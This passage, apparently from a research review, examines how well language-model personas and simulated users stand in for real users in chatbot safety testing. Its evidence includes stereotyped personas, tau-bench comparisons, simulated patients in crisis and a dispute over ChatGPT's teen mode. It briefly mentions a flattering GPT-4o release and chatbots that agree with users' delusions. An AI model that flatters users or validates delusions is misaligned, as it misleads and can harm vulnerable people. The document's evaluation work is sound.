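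One question was what it is like to belong to the group in America. Wang and colleagues made 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures of similarity for each of the four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for nonbinary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to fully see the crowds at the border. But the effect disappeared in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

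Within every group, the models' answers also varied less than real people's. On a five-point version of the questions, 100 responses from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five possible answers. Wang and colleagues tried making the models' word choice more random, but GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of real Black participants, though not all the way.

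Testers who only want to cover many situations may not need demographic labels. GPT-4 gave at least as wide a range of responses with invented people described by their pets, meals and hobbies as with people described by race, gender or age. But a tester who wants to know whether a chatbot treats Black users differently still has to signal race somehow.

Wang and colleagues ran their models in 2023 and predicted that newer ones trained in the same way would have similar faults. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, found similar problems in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. The Penn State-led team asked 126 people six open questions about their lives, such as what an average day is like. Each model then answered as each person's counterpart under four conditions. The details it was given ranged from the person's race alone to their race, age, gender,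 occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas.

The models' Hispanic personas favored words like "abuela" and "heritage", while Hispanic participants wrote mostly about everyday things such as work, people and family. Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* gives the example of a model that played a 50-year-old African American woman and talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. Real people might mention one or two of these but generally didn't mention them all.

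Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also measured how much the answers within each racial group differed in meaning. These are the scores when the models knew only the persona's race:

| Group | Real people | Model personas |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.905 | 1.101 |
| Asian | 1.857 | 1.110 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.974 | 1.190 |
| African American or Black | 1.878 | 1.388 |
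| White | 1.917 | 1.684 |

The scores are higher than the published formula allows for groups of this size, so only comparisons between them are meaningful. Some flattening is expected, because the real people differed in age, work and many other ways that the models had no information about. But this missing information can't explain why the White personas varied so much more than the others, since the models had no more information about them. Full profiles raised the overall score from 1.621 to 1.713, closing about a third of the gap with the human score of 1.910.

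The comparison may overstate the stereotyping, because the prompts specified each persona's race while the survey simply asked people to describe themselves. This gave the models more reason to mention race, but most persona descriptions do the same. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Sethi and co-authors that found no significant linguistic bias in model-written personas, so the result may depend on the prompt and the measure.

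Flattering stereotypes are harder to notice. The models' Hispanic personas had an average emotional tone of 0.81 on a scale from −1 to +1, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic participants. A persona that talks mainly about resilience and family pride would be a poor test of how a chatbot treats a Hispanic user in severe distress. Good writing can also hide stereotypes. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants compared ten model-written personas with ten by specialists in human-computer interaction who had little experience of writing personas. They found the models' personas clearer, more informative and more consistent, but also more positive and more stereotypical.

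A model that follows a persona's description too closely can exaggerate it. For example, it can separate outgoing personas from shy ones by pushing both to the ends of the scale. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that in one model, Qwen3-32B, personas high and low in a trait were on average 13.7 standard deviations apart, so the two groups would hardly ever overlap. More role-play training reduced the gap to 9.6 but made the simulated population narrower overall. A tester who checks only that each simulated user matches its description, as the Replika researchers did with questionnaires, could therefore mistake exaggeration for accuracy.

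None of these studies measured how stereotyped personas change a chatbot's failure rate. The nearest evidence comes from forecasting. In *LLM Generated Persona Is a Promise with a Catch*, Li et al. found that biases in model-written personas can push predictions of American elections and opinion surveys well away from the real results. Faults in personas can therefore change a study's conclusions, though the effect may not be as large in a safety test.

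### Groups that nobody writes, and groups that averages hide

Leaving out demographic traits is the easiest fault to correct, but the review of 63 persona studies described earlier suggests that it is common. Batzner and colleagues found that 25 studies mentioned gender as a persona trait, 19 mentioned age and 17 mentioned race or ethnicity. Only five mentioned disability, three mentioned sexual orientation and one mentioned veteran status. About half mentioned no demographic traits in their main text. Some of those studies may not have needed any, but only 22 of the 63 (35%) discussed whether their personas were representative.

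The review also found that 60% of the studies used interactions that don't resemble normal use. For example, researchers may tell a model outright that a person is liberal and opposes military expansion, but few real users would introduce themselves that way.

Batzner and colleagues propose a six-part transparency checklist. Researchers should state what task they are testing, which population the personas represent, where the persona data came from, and how closely the personas and conversations resemble real life. They should also publish enough for others to repeat the experiment, and address how far the results generalize, including differences between social groups and the influence of their own backgrounds. None of the 63 studies included a statement about the researchers' backgrounds. Because the checklist is mostly about disclosure, researchers could complete it and still use stereotyped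 personas, but readers who know the intended population can at least see who the personas leave out.

Trying to make personas representative can also leave people out. Marsden and Pröbster point out that persona sets usually have fewer than ten members, so matching them to the population excludes minority traits. In a set of eight, a group that makes up 5% of users would account for only 0.4 of a persona, so it usually gets none.

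A large random sample will usually include some members of such a group. But if the chatbot fails them, the evaluator may not realize that the failures involve the same group, because people rarely tell a chatbot everything about themselves.

The overall failure rate can also improve while a small group gets worse treatment. In the earlier example, the chatbot failed vulnerable users 10% of the time and everyone else 0.1%. Suppose an update raises the rate for vulnerable users to 12% and halves it for everyone else. The overall rate falls from 0.298% to 0.289%, and a company that tracks only this figure will record a small improvement.

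A team that uses personas can still overlook harm to a small group if it averages over them. Pruitt and Grudin describe a table in which a team scores each proposed feature from −1, if it harms or annoys a persona, to +2, if the persona loves it, and then weights the scores by market share. With shares of 50, 35 and 15, a feature that helps the two larger groups a little and harms the smallest scores 50 + 35 − 15 = 70, and might well go ahead. Pruitt and Grudin treat the table as a guide that allows exceptions. Their sets had three to six personas. They had not yet created a full persona for a disabled user, although they included accessibility information in the others.

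Both methods can include small groups if someone decides to. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues deliberately recruited 22 American Indian or Alaska Native participants, where a proportional sample of 126 Americans would have had one or two. Adding a persona takes less work than recruiting participants, but someone has to think of the group first. A large enough random sample will include members of the group even if nobody thought of it.

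### Does basing personas on real people help?

Marsden and Pröbster reject the idea that personas based on data are immune to stereotyping, and *The Persona Fidelity Gap* (2026) tests that idea on a large scale. The paper uses reviews by about 268,000 Amazon customers to build a map of preferences, in which people with similar tastes are close together. It then adds two kinds of model-played persona to the map. Free-form personas are not based on a real person, while grounded personas start from a real customer's history.

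Grounding reduced the distance between the simulated and real populations about thirtyfold, but the grounded personas covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of the range of real preferences. Within groups, their average similarity was 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 means identical tastes, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for matched real customers. This lack of variety was easy to miss because the personas ranked individual products fairly well, with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85. The study shows that personas can be right about many individual choices and still be far too alike as a group, but it used only two models, and shopping preferences are very different from conversations about self-harm.

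Adding detail without data is less promising. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that richer descriptions made simulated people less varied, and that models failed to preserve real disagreements between social groups about politics, morality and taste. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), models played many personas choosing where to click on a screen. Together, the personas chose an average of only 1.16 different options per task, so nearly all of them clicked in the same place.

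Interviews can replace a designer's guess with something a real person said. To design a learning platform for women in technology, Marsden and Pröbster interviewed nine women in Germany about their work and private lives, and asked how they would want a persona to present them. Workshops with other women in the field helped turn about 300 interview notes into six identities. Personas made this way are probably less crudely stereotyped than a model's first draft, but a trait that 10% of the group shares still has a 39% chance of appearing in none of nine interviews. All nine women were between 29 and 43, and most had graduate degrees.

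In *Persona Cases*, Faily and Flechais (2011) propose making each of a persona's characteristics traceable to the data behind it, so that others can challenge the characteristic. This helps with false traits, but it can't reveal a group the researchers never interviewed.

A model can play even a well-researched persona as a caricature. To find out whether the caricature comes from the description or the model, testers could have people from the group the persona represents play it in a few of the same scenarios, then compare the conversations.

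## Can language models stand in for real users?

Simulated users can show some of the ways a chatbot fails, but they are much less reliable for measuring how often it will fail with real people. They usually make the chatbot look better than it is, because most of them explain themselves clearly, stay polite and keep going. Some make it look worse. Researchers have measured these errors mainly in online shopping and everyday tasks, and there is much less evidence about simulations of people in crisis.

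### Four ways to make a simulated user

The simplest simulated user is a general-purpose language model given only a basic instruction, such as to act as someone who wants help with a résumé. A persona adds a character, such as an adult just diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Testers often invent the character, but they can also base it on a real conversation or record. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, describes RealUserSim, which uses 7,275 personas taken from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) describes simulated patients built from real clinical data to test a chatbot that helps people choose an antidepressant.

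Developers can also train a model on messages that people have sent to chatbots, so that it learns to write like a user. They do this because ordinary models have learned to be helpful assistants and may still write like assistants when they play a user. UserLM, for example, was trained on WildChat. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a model judge scored 998 real WildChat messages and a language model's reconstructions of them for how much they resembled a user's writing. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs and lower in 11.8%. The largest difference was in pacing, or how the writer spreads information over a conversation.

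Some designs separate what a user knows from how the user talks. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) gives the simulated user a private list of facts about one of 200 medical cases, and the chatbot learns a fact only when the user discloses it. Five personas and a neutral version each present the same case. If the chatbot does worse with one of them, that user's way of communicating is a more likely cause than the illness.

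### What makes a simulated user faithful?

Language models might stand in for real users in three ways. A simulated user's messages might be indistinguishable from a person's. A set of simulated users might match the spread of real behavior, with the right proportion of people who are curt, confused or angry. Or a test with simulated users might lead to the same verdict on the chatbot as a test with real people. A safety tester cares most about whether the verdicts match, but checking that requires real people to do the same tasks.

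Sounding human is the easiest of these to check. In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and built a simulator with separate controls for medical facts, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style. Fifteen graders tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to teenagers' mental-health problems, four clinicians used ten conversations to compare how much two candidate simulators sounded like a teenager.

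These checks can expose a bad simulator, but passing them doesn't prove that a simulator is good. A judge who reads one conversation at a time may find a polite, patient user believable and not notice that nearly all the simulated users are polite and patient. The same concern applies when developers train for believability. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a model when a judge can't tell its messages from a real user's. Human readers agreed that the training made the messages more human-like, but that doesn't show that the model covers the full range of users.

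### The same shopping tasks with people and with models

The best comparisons of verdicts reached with simulated and real users use τ-bench, a test of AI agents that handle customer service. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as returning part of an order, and the agent has to look up and change records in a database while following company policy. The agent succeeds if the database ends in the right state and the agent's replies contain the required information. A language model normally plays the customer, but a person can take its place with everything else unchanged.

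In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, attempted 115 retail tasks. It succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the simulator moved the agent's score by up to 8.9 points, which could easily be larger than the difference between two competing agents.

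The team then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, which they had set by running every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. At the hardest level the agent had failed all five times, and at the easiest it had succeeded all five times. Each person did four tasks. To compare people with simulated users, Seshadri and colleagues calculated a calibration error:

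calibration error = sum over levels of (share of human tasks at that level × |success rate with people − success rate with simulated users|).

An error of 0 would mean that the agent did equally well with both at every level. The results were as follows, in percent for success and percentage points for error:

| Participants | Agent's success rate with them | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
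| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The first row shows why averages can mislead. The tasks were spread evenly over the six levels, so the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50%, almost exactly its rate with speakers of Standard American English. The averages were close because errors in opposite directions canceled out. With American participants as a whole, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with the simulated customer, but only 39.0% of those it had completed three times in five.

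Some of this error would have appeared even without human users. If the agent's true success rate on a task is one in five, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row. Some tasks were therefore probably placed in the hardest level through bad luck, and the agent would have done better on them in any rerun. This inflates the error for every group, but it can't explain why the error was so much larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, since the tasks and levels were the same for all groups.

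The agent also served these speakers worse. It took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of their tasks, compared with 25.2% for Standard American English speakers. The gap in success remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But all the participants in one dialect group were Black and all those in the other were White, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. A test with the usual simulated customer would not have revealed the dialect gap, and asking the model to write in the dialect risks the caricature described earlier.

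Even when the agent failed with both simulated and human customers, the reasons differed. The team read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. Human customers usually caused the problem themselves, through a misunderstanding or by only partly following a request. A developer who read only the simulated failures might work on how the agent carries out instructions and overlook its difficulty with unclear ones.

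Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people carry out all 165 τ-bench tasks, three people per task, in retail and airline service, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. An index from 0 to 100 averaged six kinds of similarity to people: communication style, the amount of information in each message, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, the agent's success rate, and ratings of the agent afterward. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with the others, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

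Simulated customers were wordier and more polite than people. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Simulated customers also tended to give an order number and all other relevant details at once, where a person might just say they need help with a return. Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode". The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. At that highest rate, the measured failure rate is 22.2% instead of 36.4%, or about two-fifths lower.

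However, a simulator that sounds unlike a person can still measure an agent fairly accurately. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people, but its calibration error was 9.6 points, only slightly worse than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a higher overall index than GPT-4o but a calibration error of 17.2 points. A tester who picked the simulator with the best overall score could therefore measure the agent less accurately.

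It is also hard to correct a simulator by telling it how people behave. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt for GPT-5 mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

Participants often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the check marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those marked as successes. So the "easy mode" inflates a score that was already a poor guide to whether customers got what they wanted. Models can't simply replace customers' opinions either, since GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the agent were higher than people's by 18% of the scale.

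### Customers who can leave

The people in both τ-bench studies were also pretending. The researchers had assigned their goals, so they had no reason to lose interest. Chen studied real customers, who could lose interest, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, Chen gave a language model everything said so far and had it write the customer's next message. A second model classified both that message and the real one by how close the customer seemed to buying.

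The simulated messages closely matched the real ones for customers who eventually paid. For those who didn't, 13.5% of simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of real ones, and 40.1% weighed up the offer, compared with 21.9% of real ones. Real customers said they were busy and stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about the price. The pattern was similar when Claude and DeepSeek models played the customer. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient reduced the average error, but it then showed too little interest when simulating customers who had bought.

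The users a chatbot serves badly are often the ones who leave. A simulated user who stays when a real one would leave gives the chatbot more chances both to help and to cause harm, which could raise or lower its safety score.

### Everyday conversations

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun et al., 2026) compared simulated users with people who brought their own tasks to a chatbot. Its framework, realsim, contains 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, across 16 areas, from travel planning to mental health. For each conversation, a model summarized the user's task, and simulated users pursued the same task with GPT-4o mini. The team compared the real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions: message length, intent, feedback to the chatbot, emotion, language, personal information, knowledge, and writing mistakes.

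Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The table shows how three models behaved when given a bare instruction and when given a persona suited to the task. The disclosure gap measures the difference between the personal information the models revealed and what real users revealed, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Model playing the user | Words, bare instruction | Words, persona | Disclosure gap, bare instruction | Disclosure gap, persona |
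|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 418 | 524 | 49.6 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 2,102 | 58.0 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 309 | 412 | 57.9 | 89.0 |

Personas made all three models less realistic on both measures. A model given a life story tends to reveal it to the chatbot. This could be a more serious problem for a safety test than excessive politeness, because chatbots gave vulnerable users safer advice when Kempermann and colleagues added personal facts to the questions.

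The simulated users were also easier to please. They praised the chatbot much more often than real users did, so the test rarely exposed it to complaints. UserLM, the model trained on real messages, came closer to people on most measures and had a disclosure gap of only 22.7. It had an advantage because many of the real conversations came from the collection it had trained on. It wrote too little, at 90 words per conversation, though Liu and colleagues limited each message to 25 words.

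UserLM did badly in the shopping tasks, with an overall index of 62.0, below most of the general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues list. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent instead of playing the user, probably because it had learned how people write but was poor at following complicated instructions. Training may still work better than instructions alone. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), trained simulators rated 909 conversations about math tutoring and writing documents, and their ratings correlated better with real users' ratings than those of models given only instructions. Because the conversations had already taken place, this shows that the simulators could judge a chatbot somewhat as people do, but not that the chatbot would have behaved the same way with them as it did with real users.

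### What the chatbot already knows

A simulated user can write the same prompt as a real one and still get a different answer, because some products use stored information about their users. *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) measured this with 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. The participants pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and sent back the replies. The researchers also ran the prompts through the APIs of the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the models had no information about the user.

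The models' replies varied much more in real users' accounts than through the API. When asked to recommend companies, they named Tesla 93% of the time through the API but 35% of the time in users' accounts.

The researchers tried to reproduce this variety by placing one of three things before the question: a randomly chosen WildChat conversation, past WildChat messages relevant to the question, or a short invented profile of the user. They call these methods sock puppets, although all three used the programming interface rather than live accounts. The profiles generally produced the most varied recommendations, more varied than even those real users received. On two medical exam questions, however, the replies real users received varied most.

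A method can produce more varied answers without being more realistic. If real users see Tesla in 35% of replies, a method that produces it in 5% is as wrong as one that produces it in 65%, though it may score higher for variety. Wang, Ho and Koyejo recommend profiles as a promising method, provided the distribution of answers matches the real one. For a safety test, the same variation means that a warning that appears every time on a blank account may not appear for everyone. The study didn't test this directly, because its prompts covered recommendations, medical knowledge and simple moral questions.

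### When simulated users are too difficult

Recent models playing users can dispute a chatbot's statements more often than real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and compared the user's real next message with one a model wrote at the same point. The figures are the percentage of messages that disputed what the chatbot had said, among users who replied. The rates for real users vary slightly from model to model because the models did not all cover the same conversations.

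| Model playing the user | After a challenge: model | After a challenge: real users | After an endorsement: model | After an endorsement: real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8 | 19.7 | 25.6 | 7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0 | 21.4 | 33.0 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4 | 21.2 | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5 | 21.2 | 7.1 | 9.4 |

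Every model except Haiku argued more than people did. Luna argued equally often whether the chatbot agreed or disagreed with it, but its objections depended on whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a belief that a model judge considered false, Luna objected 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. In one conversation, the user believed that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot partly agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained what was wrong with it.

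This part of the analysis was exploratory and relied on a model from the same family as Luna to decide what was false. But if the tendency extends to personas with delusions, it could ruin the test. Chatbots do harm by agreeing with a delusion, and a simulated user who then corrects the chatbot would interrupt the escalation the tester wants to observe. So a user who argues more can still make the chatbot look safer. A detailed persona might suppress the tendency, though instructions only reduced it. When Huang told Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown, the rate at which it objected to endorsements of false beliefs fell from 56.6% to 41.3% in the conversations tested.

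Simulated users can also trust a chatbot too little or too much. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, repeated an experiment called Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. When the answer began confidently, with phrases such as "I'm certain it's", people relied on it 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the topic. When the AI sounded unsure, they relied on it 6% to 15% of the time.

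Wang and Hu used open models from the Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Phi 3.5 families, with up to 72 billion parameters. The smallest Qwen model never relied on an answer, while Phi 3.5 mini relied on unsure answers 66% to 93% of the time. The most accurate model, Mistral Small, was off by an average of 22.5 points. That is only a little better than using people's overall average for every case, which was off by 27.2 points. Giving the models varied personas brought Phi's reliance rates closer to people's but made the differences it showed between subjects less accurate.

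None of these was a frontier model, and a stronger one might do better. The errors still matter when a test depends on the user's reaction. The test will understate the danger of wrong answers if the simulated user never believes the chatbot, and overstate it if the user believes everything.

The simulated user causes some of the failures attributed to the agent. Seshadri and colleagues attributed 40% of the failed simulated conversations they read to the simulated customer alone, but the benchmark counts every failed conversation against the agent. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, all four models trained to imitate people or play characters produced lower success rates than real people did. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following the task rather than to greater realism.

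### From shopping to people in crisis

The findings from shopping tasks are a reason to distrust simulated users in crisis, but they don't show how to correct for the simulation's errors. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to clinical conversations. When a customer leaves out an order number, the refund is delayed and the agent can ask for it, but a person who is thinking about suicide may deliberately leave out the most important fact, and the test measures whether the chatbot notices.

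The closest evidence comes from simulated patients with depression. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people in an existing set of conversations about depression. Seven language models, one proprietary and six open, played the patients in two published systems for training counselors, and the open model gpt-oss-20b played the counselor. The simulated patients wrote longer messages than the human patients, varied less from one another and recovered faster. At every point in the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients' messages stayed focused on the problem, with little reflection, whereas the simulated patients began to move on by about the third turn.

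The choice of simulation system affected realism more than the size of the model did. Twenty mental-health professionals largely agreed with the benchmark about which simulated patients were more realistic (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). But because real therapy sessions are private, the human conversations were crowdsourced or acted. The comparison therefore shows how models differ from people portraying depression.

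If a simulated patient feels better after three replies, almost any chatbot will look helpful. The dangerous part of the conversation also ends early, which could hide failures that develop slowly. *EmoPatient* (2026) offers weaker evidence of a similar problem in palliative care. In its examples, patients played by a model with ordinary instructions took very bad news calmly, while a simulator designed to direct their emotions produced shock, fear and mixed feelings. Expert approval doesn't rule out such faults. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), six clinicians interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. Four found them moderately realistic, one very realistic and one slightly realistic.

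How people communicate probably matters in health conversations, as it does in shopping. Matos and colleagues used five patient personas and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians to test how well four language models judged the urgency of symptoms. They found that the way a patient communicated could significantly change the result. Testing with a simulator that reproduces patients' symptoms accurately but not how they communicate may therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

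The companion and mental-health tests described earlier deliberately use simulated users chosen or told to keep pressing, which may make them more persistent than real people. The shopping results suggest that a simulated person in crisis will, by default, be too clear and too easily reassured. They don't show whether one told to persist would be easier or harder to reassure than a real person.

Because researchers can't ask people in crisis to try out chatbots that may harm them, they could test this with the method of Chen and Huang, who gave a model the beginning of a real conversation and compared its next message with what the person actually wrote. A company with permission to study conversations with people in crisis could find out whether simulated users stay distressed, hide their plans or leave as often as real ones do. However, the comparison covers only one message at a time,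 as OpenAI's replays do.

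## What happened when both approaches were applied to the same chatbots?

Persona-based tests and samples of real use have rarely contradicted each other about the same chatbot, mainly because they have rarely measured the same thing. In the dispute over ChatGPT for Teens, a watchdog measured how ChatGPT answers invented teenagers in crisis, while OpenAI cited the hotline messages it showed to real teenagers. Two overall rankings of eleven models agreed almost perfectly, but it isn't clear why. Before OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, its experiments with users had good results, but a few expert testers were uneasy and turned out to be right. Individual tragedies drew attention to delusion and self-harm before either kind of test had measured them.

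### ChatGPT for Teens, October 2026

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) is a before-and-after test. Testers sent prompts from teenage accounts between July 13 and August 17, then repeated them on similar accounts between August 25 and September 28, after the launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource. These are ChatGPT's replies to those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's:

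| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Offered at least one of these resources | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, 26% of replies offered no resource, which is the reported miss rate of more than one in four. Before the launch, the rate was 23%, a difference of about six prompts that could easily be chance. The test is therefore much better evidence that ChatGPT often fails to refer teenagers to resources than that teen mode made this worse. The fall in hotline numbers is less likely to be chance. If the 201 prompts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, but some prompts belonged to the same sequence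 of messages, so the evidence is weaker than that.

Factors other than teen mode may also have caused the fall. The Institute acknowledges that the underlying model could have changed between the two periods. Replies also became about half as long, which may be why they mentioned fewer hotlines and professionals and included far fewer follow-up questions. Nearly all replies to the 201 prompts included a question for the teenager before the launch, often a safety check such as whether they felt faint, but only 13% did afterward.

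The miss rate depends on what counts as a referral. After the launch, 94% of replies encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult, so counting that advice as a referral would put the miss rate at 6% or less. Requiring more than that advice is reasonable because the adult at home may be part of the problem. One of the Institute's personas, a 14-year-old called Amara, lives with an abusive father.

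The results also vary widely by topic. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts, from 64% to 32% on psychosis, and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but it rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. The overall average depends on how many prompts the Institute used on each topic, and real teenagers will bring up a different mix. If they raised only depression and substance use, hotline referrals would rise overall when substance use made up more than about 53% of the messages that warranted one, even if ChatGPT treated each topic as it did in the test.

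OpenAI's reply, as Fried reported, was that real users under 18 had seen more hotline resources over the same period. The relation between that figure and the Institute's is

hotline displays per conversation = (share of conversations that warrant a hotline × how often ChatGPT shows one in them) + (share that don't × how often ChatGPT shows one anyway).

The Institute measured only how often ChatGPT names a hotline when one is warranted, and only for its own prompts. Suppose that 1% of teenagers' conversations warrant a hotline. Before the launch, ChatGPT shows a hotline in 33% of these conversations and 0.1% of the rest, or 429 times per 100,000 conversations. After the launch, it shows a hotline in 23% of the conversations that warrant one and 0.4% of the rest, or 626 times per 100,000. In this example, displays rise by 46% even though a teenager who needs a hotline is less likely to see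 one.

The numbers are invented, but unnecessary referrals do happen. The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one in reply to 27 of them. If OpenAI's figure is a total rather than a rate, it would also rise as ChatGPT identified more users as teenagers, which may have happened as OpenAI gradually rolled out teen mode.

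OpenAI could settle the matter by drawing random samples of under-18 conversations from before and after the launch. Clinicians would read only the teenager's messages and decide whether a hotline was warranted, before anyone checked whether ChatGPT had shown one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 33% to 23%, they would need about 310 conversations that warranted a hotline from each period. If one conversation in 200 warrants a hotline, they would have to sample about 62,000 per period, which is too many for clinicians to read. A model could pick out the likely ones, as long as clinicians also checked some of the conversations it had passed over. Only OpenAI has the data, and the Institute has asked it to share the results of its internal evaluations.

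### The missing parental alerts

For its separate test of parental alerts, the Youth AI Safety Institute divided more than a dozen new free accounts among four personas. They were Amara, who was suicidal; a 13-year-old who cut herself; and two older girls with eating disorders. Each persona had a backstory, a set of opening disclosures and instructions for making them more serious as the conversation went on. Conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No alert arrived, either within OpenAI's one-hour target or later.

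The linking delay that OpenAI cited in its defense is about three hours. Some of the Institute's accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for more, so the possible alert rate depends on how many were working properly. If twelve were working properly and none produced an alert, the true alert rate for such conversations is probably below 22%, using the same 95% standard as before. If only five were, the rate could be as high as 45%, and parents would still not be alerted to most of these conversations.

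The Institute received four alerts during its longer tests, in which single accounts sent hundreds of crisis prompts over several weeks. Before the launch, one account sent 990 prompts, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource, and triggered two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. An account opened later sent 450 prompts, 251 of which warranted a resource, and triggered two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the alert's topic. The Institute infers that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a message is.

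That may be right, but the accounts that produced alerts were also weeks old and paid, whereas the new ones were free. Alerts about eating disorders began only on September 10, so a new account that ran an eating-disorder persona before then couldn't have produced such an alert. The Institute suspects that a teenager who had used ChatGPT for months, but only for homework, would be no better protected than a new user. It could check by linking an account, using it only for homework for a month, and then running Amara's conversation on it.

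OpenAI could answer the question for real users by publishing how many conversations on properly linked accounts met its standard for an alert and how many alerts it sent. Those figures would still omit conversations in which its systems failed to recognize a crisis, so clinicians would also need to read a sample of conversations that hadn't triggered an alert.

### Age checks and break reminders

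The same dispute produced other results that may be compatible, though they look contradictory. Testers posing as young teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They mentioned middle school and eventually said they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved them to teen mode. OpenAI told Fried that its system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age, with some added protections in the meantime. The test therefore ended before an estimate was due. It still shows that a 13-year-old can spend a week in the adult version, which Fowler considers far too long.

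A sample of real accounts could show how quickly OpenAI moves suspected minors to teen mode, but not easily how many minors the system misses, because even OpenAI doesn't know users' true ages. To measure that, researchers would have to recruit teenagers who already use adult accounts and verify their ages.

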